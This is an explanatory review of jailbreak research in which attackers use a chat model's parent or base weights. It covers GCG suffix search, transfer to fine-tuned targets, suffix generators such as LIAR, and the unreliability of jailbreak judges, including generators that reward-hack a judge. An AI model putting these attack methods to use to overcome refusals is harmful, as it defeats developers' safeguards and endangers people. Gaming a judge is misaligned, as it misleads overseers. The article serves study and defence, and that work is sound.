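# Jailbreak attacks that use a model's weights from before fine-tuning

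## What an earlier version of a model gives an attacker

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI chat model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Most methods for finding jailbreaks work on the target model itself, either by using its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or by sending it prompts and reading the replies. A smaller line of research uses an earlier version of the model. Developers make nearly every chat model by further training, or fine-tuning, an earlier model. Often anyone can download that earlier model. An attacker who has it can use it to search for jailbreaks or write prompts, and then try the results on the finished model. A company can do the same to find its own product's weaknesses before attackers do.

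The earlier version is the parent model and the finished one is the target model. The parent's usefulness to an attacker depends on which stage of training it comes from, what else the attacker can see, and what the attacker uses it for.

### How a chat model comes about

The developer first pretrains a network on a large body of text, adjusting its weights $\theta$ so that it assigns a high probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers the sum of $-\log p_\theta(x_s \mid x_{1:s-1})$ over the tokens $x_s$ of the text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests or to help with them, so if a user asks how to pick a lock, it may answer or it may continue with more questions about locks, since a list of questions is also plausible text.

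Instruction tuning makes the base model helpful by training it on requests paired with good answers, a step that papers usually call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Safety alignment teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), lists instruction tuning and alignment tuning as separate parts of one stage. In practice the two overlap. *From Models to Services*, a review of the security of hosted models by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), counts SFT as a means of alignment, and a single set of example answers can teach both helpfulness and refusal. A version that follows instructions but has not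 yet learned to refuse may therefore never have existed, unless the developer made one on purpose.

A company may then train the chat model again on material of its own, such as support transcripts or source code. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, a study of jailbreaks that pass from a released model to its fine-tuned descendants, write this stage as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{1:k-1})\Big],$$

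where $x$ is a prompt from the company's data and $y$ the answer it wants. This is the pretraining loss again, applied to answers. The difference that matters for an attacker is the starting point: the company begins from the parent's weights, and so the target usually keeps much of the parent's internal structure. Some companies never hold the weights at all. They upload their data to a provider, which does the fine-tuning and hosts the result, and in that case the parent may be as closed to outsiders as the target.

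Developers vary in how much of this sequence they publish. The Chinese company Alibaba has released a base version and a final version of Qwen3 8B. The Allen Institute for AI publishes more stages of its OLMo models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside language models, used public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of OLMo 2 7B from before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and after a last round of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B has three separate lines of post-training that start from one base model, and one of them skips SFT. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model family whose developers keep a repository for each post-training stage and also publish the SFT data and preference pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release, covering pretraining through reinforcement learning.

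Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their leading models or of the earlier versions of those models, so an attacker could get them only through a leak. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a base model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, spread over file-sharing networks about a week after Meta announced the model.

### Three situations under one name

"Weights from before fine-tuning" can thus mean several things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

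An attacker may have the base model from before safety alignment, while the target is the aligned chat model that the same developer made from it. For example, Alibaba has published both the base and finished versions of Qwen3 8B. An attacker doesn't need the base version to examine the target's weights, since those are public too. The base version is useful because it will produce text that the finished model won't.

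In the second situation, the parent is a publicly available chat model that is already aligned, and the target is a company's private fine-tune of it. The parent refuses harmful requests, and the attacker hopes that an attack that overcomes its refusals will also work on the fine-tune. The names used for the parent can be misleading. Tan and colleagues, who study this case, call it "pretrained" even though it is aligned. *Misrouter* (2026), which tests a similar relation in mixture-of-experts models (networks that send each token through a few of many sub-networks), calls it the "base model". Below, "base model" still means only a pure text predictor, and "parent" means any earlier version.

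Only the developer has some versions, such as intermediate checkpoints and helpful-only models. A helpful-only model is tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, typically to measure what a system could do for somebody who got past its refusals. An outsider cannot download these versions, but can make a rough substitute by training the refusals out of any open chat model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Smaller and older models cost less. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, through the company's own service, undid its refusals for under $0.20.

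### Companies that build on open weights

Companies often fine-tune a public model and keep the resulting version private. Smalley (2026) reported in November, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, on the two committees' investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees found that such models attract both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

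Cursor's own model, Composer 2, is the best-documented example. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor compared candidate models on coding knowledge, tracking program state, and predicting Cursor's internal code. It chose Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained it further on a large body of data, most of it code, added a short supervised stage on coding tasks, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the parameters. A company that instead fine-tunes a model for an afternoon on a few thousand support tickets changes it much less, so attacks developed on the original would probably transfer more easily.

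An attacker also has to know which model is the parent. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere disclosed only after releasing Composer 2 that it had built the model on Kimi. Airbnb was more open about its customer service agent, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, a model its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee complains that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. This secrecy hinders an attacker, though perhaps only slightly. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that sends an application a handful of crafted queries and infers which model is behind it. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy in eight interactions, even without access to the application's hidden instructions.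 Recognising the ancestor of a heavily retrained model is presumably harder than identifying a known version, but *Misrouter* also lists such fingerprinting as a way to choose a parent to work on.

Smalley and Jones report no jailbreak built on Kimi or Qwen and aimed at these companies. The committees are worried about dependence on Beijing, and Cursor has told them it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Switching to an American open-weight parent would not protect against jailbreaks that use the parent's weights, since anyone could download those too.

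### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to the target. Tan and colleagues use three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, weights, internal activations, and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can send prompts and read the answers, and so can refine an attack by trial and error. With no-box access, the attacker has to prepare a prompt without ever having seen the target respond.

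None of these grades quite fits an attacker who has the parent's weights, because that attacker has different levels of access to the parent and the target. Tan and colleagues therefore record both. Their attacker has white-box access to the parent and no-box access to the target, and knows that the target was fine-tuned from the parent, but knows nothing about the fine-tuning data, procedure or settings. The attacker may fine-tune the parent on unrelated data to make practice targets, but may not query the real target.

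*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same assumptions for models that take images as well as text, and calls the result a "grey-box threat". *Misrouter* also uses "gray-box" in this sense, but applies it to a target that accepts queries from the public.

Elsewhere the word means other things:

- Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, apply it to an attack that reads the probabilities the target assigns to each token. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) does much the same, with grey-box as partial access that mostly comes down to such probabilities. They are valuable because they give a graded signal: the attacker can watch a refusal weaken before it breaks.
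- Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, mean control of the chat template, the fixed markup that software wraps around a user's message, without access to the weights.
- Dong and colleagues put fine-tuning rights under the heading, together with tampering with the documents a model retrieves and planting hidden triggers in training. An attacker who can fine-tune the target changes the target itself, which an owner of the parent cannot do.
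- *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls an attack gray-box if the attacker merely observes the target's responses, which is what Tan and colleagues call black-box.

Here, grey-box access means the attacker has the parent's weights but not the target's. This definition doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the target while developing a prompt, which affects how impressive a result is. An attacker who can try a thousand prompts on the target and keep the best has far more help than one who must finish the prompt without testing it there.

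### Generator and judge

A search for jailbreaks needs candidate prompts and a way to tell which of them worked. An attacker can use the earlier version of the model as a generator to write the prompts, or as a judge to determine whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a success.

Safety alignment can make a model worse at both writing attack prompts and judging the answers. An aligned model asked for a prompt that will draw dangerous instructions out of another system may well recognise the request as harmful and refuse, a tendency that experiments on matched pairs of models have since measured. An aligned judge has to grade the kind of text it was trained to avoid. It may refuse to give a verdict, or mark an answer as harmful because the topic is alarming, even if the answer contains nothing useful. Aligned models can still be used to some extent. Park and colleagues, for instance,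 had GPT-4, an aligned model, decide which of their attacks had succeeded, though how far any judge can be trusted is a separate question.

A base model, by contrast, will write almost anything, but it hasn't learned to follow instructions such as "rate this answer", so it needs worked examples or extra training before it is good for either job. A helpful-only model would spare the attacker that work, so the versions that developers keep private are the most convenient for an attacker to use.

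An attacker can also use the parent's weights without having the parent write anything. A search algorithm can build the attack prompt token by token, using gradients from the parent to guide its choices. An aligned parent is better for this purpose, because the algorithm can then search for prompts that overcome the parent's refusals.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It appends a string of tokens $\delta$, the suffix, to a harmful request $x$, and looks for the suffix that makes an agreeable opening $y^*$, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible:

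$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x \oplus \delta),$$

where $\oplus$ stands for joining the two texts. One cannot nudge a token a little in a better direction, as one could a number, because there is nothing between one token and the next. GCG therefore uses the gradient only as a hint. For every position in the suffix it estimates which replacement tokens would lower the loss, tries out a batch of single swaps, keeps the best one, and starts over. The method bets that a model which has begun to comply will go on complying.

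Suffixes found on one model often work on others. Zhou and colleagues originally reported that suffixes optimised on open models succeeded in 86.6% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, two closed models that were current in 2023 and have long been superseded. This transfer makes the parent's weights useful to an attacker, because GCG needs gradients and an attacker can't get them from a private target.

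GCG has known weaknesses. Its suffixes are mostly gibberish, and as Dong and colleagues point out, a simple filter that measures how improbable a text is will catch them. Lin and colleagues also doubt its objective. They had GCG search for single-token suffixes on the chat model Vicuna-7B, and its five most frequent choices produced harmful answers to between 12% and 81% of requests. Another single character, which they had found by accident, reached 100%. They suspect that the search is too narrow because it aims for one opening phrase, while harmful answers can begin in many ways. The test was harsh, since GCG normally has twenty or more tokens and is very unstable with one. Still, a suffix with a low loss may not produce a harmful answer, so someone has to check the answers themselves.

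### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Let $J$ be a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and let $f(x_i)$ be the model's answer to the $i$-th of $N$ attack prompts. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(x_i)\big).$$

For attacks that start from a parent, Tan and colleagues add the transfer success rate (TSR), which counts a prompt only if it succeeds on both models:

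$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f_{\text{parent}}(x_i)\big) \wedge J\big(f_{\text{target}}(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose an attacker builds 100 prompts on the parent. Sixty succeed there, and 45 of those also succeed on the target. The parent's ASR is 60% and the TSR is 45%, but 75% of the prompts that worked on the parent (45 of 60) also worked on the target. A reader who takes the TSR for the share of successes that survive fine-tuning will underestimate how much the target has inherited. The TSR can never exceed the parent's ASR, so a weak attack gets a low TSR even if all its successes transfer. The TSR also differs from the target's ASR, which includes prompts that fail on the parent but work on the target. If there are five such prompts, the target's ASR is 50%.

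Papers also differ in whether they calculate ASR by prompt or by harmful request, with several tries allowed for each request. If an attacker tries each of ten requests ten times and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 10% when counted by prompt and 100% when counted by request.

The criteria for judging an answer differ just as much. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. When they checked 80 answers by hand, the rule had classified 74 correctly. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule, which also requires the model to produce the intended agreeable opening. They report the rate of non-refusal separately because fine-tuning alone can make a model refuse less often, and the attack shouldn't be credited with those answers. The rate of harmful answers can be high even without an attack. Falcon-7B, one of the chat models that Lin and colleagues tested,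 gave harmful answers to 73% of harmful requests without an attack and 84% with one. The same attack raised Vicuna-7B's rate from 3% to 100%.

Even with the same judge and attack prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) can change with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Park and colleagues varied only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety. One attack's ASR rose from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, and another's fell from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. At least one personality raised the ASR in 18 of 21 pairings of a model with an attack. Without an attack, the harmful requests failed under every system prompt, so the personalities had not simply switched off the refusals. Companies that fine-tune an open model nearly always run it under their own system prompt, so a transfer rate that a laboratory measured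 without one may be much higher or lower than the product's rate.

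## Training a judge of harmful output: Explore, Establish, Exploit

A tester who wants to automate the search for jailbreaks has to automate the judging as well. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, did both at the AI company DeepMind. One model wrote questions, another answered them, and a third classified the answers as offensive or harmless. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.)

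The target, the generator and the judge were all Gopher models. The target and the generator both used the base model with 280 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, so their weights were identical. A hand-written prompt turned the target into a chatbot, and the generator's prompt began a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The judge was a Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on conversations in which paid adversaries had provoked chatbots.

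The generator wrote half a million questions, and the judge marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, 18,444 in all. The researchers then used the judge's scores to improve the generator. Showing it examples of questions that had drawn offensive replies raised the rate to 7.7%, and fine-tuning it on them raised the rate to 8.7%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the judge's score, reached 42.3%, far above the 11.7% for questions that the paid adversaries had written. But 78% of the questions from reinforcement learning contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Penalizing the generator more for drifting from its original predictions kept the questions more varied but lowered the rate to 13.9%.

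These counts come from the judge, which misclassified 15.5% of its test utterances. The test utterances came from deliberately provocative conversations, so the judge may have been more accurate on ordinary replies, but the true number of offensive replies could still be well below 18,444. The judge had also learned to rely partly on an utterance's position in the conversation. In its training conversations, the human adversary always spoke first, so offensive remarks were concentrated in the odd-numbered turns. When the researchers ran the judge on the generator's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. Putting "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn, cut the share it flagged by a factor of 3.5.

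Perez and colleagues expected a generator that shares the target's weights to be good at finding the target's problems. In one case, the generator asked for an organisation's email address, which the target had memorised. They counted the shared weights as an advantage for the company over outside attackers, who could not access the model. An outsider who can download the model that a target was fine-tuned from now has part of that advantage.

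### Labels from the target's own output

DeepMind's researchers could start from an existing set of labelled conversations. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that a tester who already has a good classifier has little need to search for failures, because the classifier could filter the model's training data or its answers. The paper instead considers a tester who has only a rough idea of what failure looks like and must build the classifier by studying the target model.

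The tester first samples a large number of outputs from the target (Explore). Many will resemble each other, so the tester turns each one into a vector, using the target's internal activations, sorts the vectors into clusters, and draws equally from every cluster. People then decide which labels the outputs need and apply them, and the tester trains five classifiers on the result (Establish). Finally, the tester trains a prompt generator by reinforcement learning (Exploit). In outline, its reward for a prompt $x$ is

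$$R(x) = s\big(f(x)\big) + \lambda\, d(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the target's continuation of the prompt, $s$ is the classifiers' confidence that the continuation is harmful, $d(x)$ measures how much the prompt differs from the others in its batch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference.

Casper and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, looking for toxic text. To measure the result cheaply, they used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. It classified fewer than 1% of the model's unprompted sentences as toxic, and 31% of its continuations of the generator's prompts. When they removed $d(x)$ from the reward, the generator collapsed into repeating "would" and "you" and elicited no toxic text.

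In their larger experiment, the researchers looked for false statements from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, with 175 billion parameters). Contractors labelled 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, with two people labelling each statement. The researchers added "neither" only after seeing how much of the output was opinion, vague, or too obscure for most people to judge. By the combined labels, 60% of the statements were true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two labellers agreed on only 60.5% of the statements.

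For comparison, the researchers trained a judge on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims marked true or false, and another on ChatGPT's labels for the same 20,000 statements. They then trained generators against each judge.

| Labels behind the judge | Ordinary statements it marked false | Continuations of attack prompts it marked false | What the generator drew out |
|---|---|---|---|
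| People's labels on GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Political claims, some resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT's labels on GPT-3's statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and code-like nonsense |

When each generator was scored by the judge used to train it, the one trained with the CREAK judge was the most successful, but its text showed no tendency to be false. The generator had found what the judge mistook for falsehood, a failure known as reward hacking. This can happen wherever a judge's score serves as the reward, including in large-scale training with written rubrics. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. On held-out data similar to their own training data, the CREAK classifiers recognised 75% of false claims, while those trained on people's labels recognised only 44%.

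The comparison favours labelling the target's own output, but it doesn't show that the 74% were false, because that figure is also the judge's count. Few of the labelled statements concerned politics, and many of the continuations printed in the paper are garbled fragments. Casper and colleagues take the political theme as a sign that their classifiers had generalised to a new kind of falsehood, but it could also be a milder case of reward hacking.

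### Starting the judge from base weights

"Explore, Establish, Exploit" made its classifiers by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small model that predicts missing words and is unrelated to either target. A tester who has the target's base weights could fine-tune those into a judge instead.

One benefit of such a judge is that it wouldn't refuse to grade harmful text. Researchers already choose judge models to avoid such refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six ways of judging, five of which call on a general-purpose language model, and uses an "uncensored" model for those five so that refusals don't count as errors of the method. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, say they chose their judge models mainly for low refusal rates.

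A judge with the same pretraining as the target would also share its knowledge, so it would probably understand an answer that used a rare language or an obscure technical term from the pretraining text. But where that text was wrong or sparse, both models are likely to make the same mistakes, and the judge may accept false instructions as real ones. Perez and colleagues warned that biases in the training text limit both the generator and the classifier. If the generator seldom writes about a topic and the judge can't recognise harm in it, more sampling is unlikely to reveal that harm.

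The clearest current examples of trained judges are guard models, classifiers that companies run beside a chat model to screen prompts and answers. Researchers often use them to score jailbreaks too. Developers start them from different stages:

- Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* comes from base weights. Meta took the pretrained checkpoint of Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, removed the sub-networks that handle only some of the tokens, and fine-tuned what remained to classify content. Its smaller Llama Guard 3-1B also started from a pretrained model.
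- Alibaba's guard comes from aligned weights. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 on more than 1.19 million examples. The team still needed a base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Base, to write unsafe answers for the training set, because aligned models rarely produce any.
- OpenAI built its guard on GPT-OSS, which it had released as an already aligned reasoning model. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists it together with three guards that other developers built on Qwen models: PolyGuard, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard. Its descriptions of those three give the model family but not the training stage.

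The Qwen team's 4-billion-parameter guard had an average F1 score of 83.7 on seven English tests of judging answers, against 67.5 for Llama Guard 4. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful with the share of harmful answers that the guard flags.) This is weak evidence that aligned weights make the better start, because the two guards also differ in their training data and definitions of harm, and the Qwen team counted the better of its guard's two settings on each test. Training on a million grading examples probably removes most of an aligned model's reluctance to read harmful text, so base weights should matter more to a tester with only a few thousand labels.

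### The judge implicit in a pair of models

Someone with both a base model and its aligned version can get a rough judge of harmful output without labels by comparing the probabilities the two models give to the same answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, but also penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The objective, which Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, also take as their starting point, is for each prompt

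$$\max_{p}\; \sum_y p(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. To find the best $p$, define

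$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is at its highest, zero, only when $p = p^*$. So if training finds the optimum, the aligned model is $p^*$:

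$$p_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The score is positive when alignment has made an answer more probable, because the ratio is then above one, and negative when alignment has made it less probable. The developer doesn't have to publish the reward model, because the two sets of weights contain the same information up to the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$. Direct preference optimization uses the same identity to avoid training a separate reward model.

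Suppose a harmful request has only two possible answers, a refusal with a reward of $+1$ and a harmful answer with a reward of $-1$, and let $\beta = 0.5$. The base model refuses with probability 0.20 and complies with probability 0.80. Multiplying by $e^{2}$ and $e^{-2}$ gives 1.478 and 0.108, which sum to $Z = 1.586$. After division by $Z$, the aligned model refuses with probability 0.932 and complies with probability 0.068. Now forget the rewards and try to recover them from the probabilities alone:

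$$0.5 \log\frac{0.932}{0.20} \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.5\log\frac{0.068}{0.80} \approx -1.23.$$

The two scores are 2 apart, exactly like the true rewards. Both are too low by the same 0.23, which is $\beta \log Z$.

With real models nobody can compute that constant, because it requires a sum over every possible answer, and it also changes from prompt to prompt. If the base model already refuses another harmful request 99% of the time, alignment can change little, so with the same rewards the refusal scores almost 0 instead of 0.77. The ratio can therefore rank answers to one prompt, but no single threshold on it separates harmful from harmless answers across prompts, which the judge $J$ in a success rate must do.

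Some evidence suggests that the ranking works on real models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, computed the ratio for four pairs of models, including Llama-2-7b and its chat version, on safe and harmful answers to the same harmful queries. The safe answers tended to score higher in all four pairs, although the plots cover only the lowest-scoring 15% of the answers. The paper's main result is that an attacker can also use this ratio to produce harmful text.

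Haldar and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the ranking. They prove that two other alignment methods, KTO and BCO, in effect estimate a statistical distance between the distributions of preferred and rejected answers, so information about how the two distributions differ ends up in the aligned weights.

The ratio has drawbacks as a judge of jailbreaks, however. It measures what alignment encouraged or discouraged, which includes tone and format as well as safety. If the developer aligned an instruction-tuned model but the comparison uses the base model, the ratio also reflects the instruction tuning. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can get extreme scores from length alone. A successful jailbreak makes a harmful answer probable under the aligned model, so the answer may score well just when the attack has worked. Scoring the answer against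 the plain request, without the attack's wording, should reduce this problem, but it can't help if alignment never covered that kind of harm.

### How often judges are wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a success rate badly if most attacks fail. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of those that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

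$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

If 5% of answers are truly harmful, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% labels 14% of them harmful, nearly three times the true rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if the judge's error rates differ between attacks, the judge can also rank the attacks in the wrong order.

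Repeated tries make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-f)^K$. If a model refuses every time, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals will still report a success on about 60% of requests after 90 tries, and on 98% after 400.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures such errors against human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and kept only the answers that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had marked as harmful. Human raters then scored 6,642 of these on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and found 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.) The raters ignored whether the content was correct, so the other 78% were mostly refusals, evasions and answers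 that didn't address the request.

The same researchers tested four more judges on a part of this set in which half the answers were harmful. Most scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The test was harder than everyday use because it had no easy refusals, only answers that were truly harmful or that StrongREJECT had wrongly judged harmful. But testers face a similar task when they use one judge to pick out successful attacks and another to confirm them.

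Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, benefits most from these errors. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed. The researchers also tracked several attacks as they ran, and people did not rate later answers as consistently more harmful than early ones. An attack that optimises against a judge may therefore devote much of its search to exploiting the judge's mistakes. A weak judge can also inflate estimates of how well attacks transfer from a parent to its target.

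Some judges still only check for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, a 2026 study, uses such a rule as its primary measure. The rule counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases, so a line of gibberish would count. The study also reports every result with a language model as judge, to check that its conclusions don't depend on this rule.

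Requiring several judges to agree helps only up to a point. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time, far worse than guessing. Common ancestry may explain part of this, since at least two of the judges derive from Meta's Llama models, but the study did not separate its effect from those of similar training data or difficult cases.

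How many judges must agree also changes which model looks safest. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges to assess attacks on three of Anthropic's Claude models. If one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as a success, the success rate is 10.39% on Opus 4.8 and 9.91% on Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, the rates are 1.37% and 4.11%, so Fable 5.1 goes from looking slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.8 to looking three times as vulnerable.

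Strict judging can miss successful attacks that look like refusals. In that study, a model sometimes declined to help manipulate a person and then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that reads only the opening of such an answer will miss the tactics. The Qwen team's guard reports refusal separately from harm, so a tester can at least find answers that contain both.

An answer can also comply fully with a harmful request but be useless. Wu and colleagues assembled 154 answers that models had deliberately written to sound harmful but be factually wrong. Five existing judging methods, all using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's rubric was the most lenient. Letting a simple judge search the web barely changed its acceptance rate (57.8% without search and 57.1% with it).

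Their own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and checks each step against web sources. It then identifies which steps depend on others, checks that they come in a workable order, and scores how far someone could get by following the whole answer. It accepted 42% of the deliberately false answers, which is still a lot, although nobody had independently confirmed that every answer in the set was wrong. The researchers also put the steps of ordinary how-to guides in an unworkable order. SEAV then rejected 61% of the guides it had accepted before, and StrongREJECT rejected 1.5% of those it had accepted.

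When Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to answers that earlier benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes on three of the four benchmarks. Those attacks had still bypassed the model's refusals, so a developer who wants the model to refuse should count them as alignment failures. But the original success rates overestimated the practical help an attacker would get. A judge built from the target's own base weights would have difficulty correcting those rates without outside sources, since it may make the same factual errors as the target.

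## Training a base model to write adversarial prompts: AdvPrompter, ADV-LLM and LIAR

Perez and colleagues let their generator write any question that might provoke an offensive reply. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular harmful request needs a narrower generator that takes the request and writes a suffix to put after it. GCG also produces suffixes, but it needs a new search for every request, which takes 15 minutes or more, while a language model can write a suffix in a second or two.

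Three methods use a language model to write adversarial suffixes, but they need very different amounts of training. LIAR uses a base model without further training. AdvPrompter fine-tunes a base model for about 16 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips, and ADV-LLM fine-tunes an aligned model for up to two days on eight A100s. All three were tested mainly on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published along with GCG.

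### LIAR: sampling an untrained model

In *LIAR*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) gave each harmful request to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter base model from 2019, and had it generate continuations. GPT-2 has had no safety training and isn't told to write an attack, so its continuations read like fragments of blog posts and lessons. The researchers appended each continuation to the request and sent the result to the target. If any answer was harmful, they counted the attack on that request as successful. The method needs only the target's answers, not its weights or token probabilities.

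Most of these suffixes fail, so the attack's success depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for a judge's false alarms. With $p = 0.01$, that chance is 9.6% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500.

Against Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, a single GPT-2 suffix succeeded 12.6% of the time. With ten suffixes per request, at least one worked for 53% of the requests, and with 100, at least one worked for 97%. Llama-2-7B chat, from the same year, was much more resistant. A single suffix succeeded 0.65% of the time, and at least one worked for 3.9% of the requests with 100 suffixes and 9.3% with 1,000.

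The formula predicts 48% for Llama-2 after 100 tries and over 99% after 1,000. It fails because 0.65% is an average over 104 requests that differ in difficulty. If request $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the share of $n$ requests broken after $k$ tries is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

Suppose four of the 104 requests succeed 17% of the time and the other 100 never do. The average success rate is then 0.65%, but 100 tries at each request would break only those four, or 3.9%. Repeated tries soon break the requests that the target refuses weakly, but have little effect on the rest.

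For Vicuna-13B, the LIAR papers give the success rate of a single try as 0.94% in some places and 10.94% in another. The correct figure must be 10.94%, because with an average of 0.94%, ten tries could break at most about 9% of the requests, and the measured figure is 31%. The 9% is what the simple formula predicts for that average, and uneven difficulty among the requests can only lower the result.

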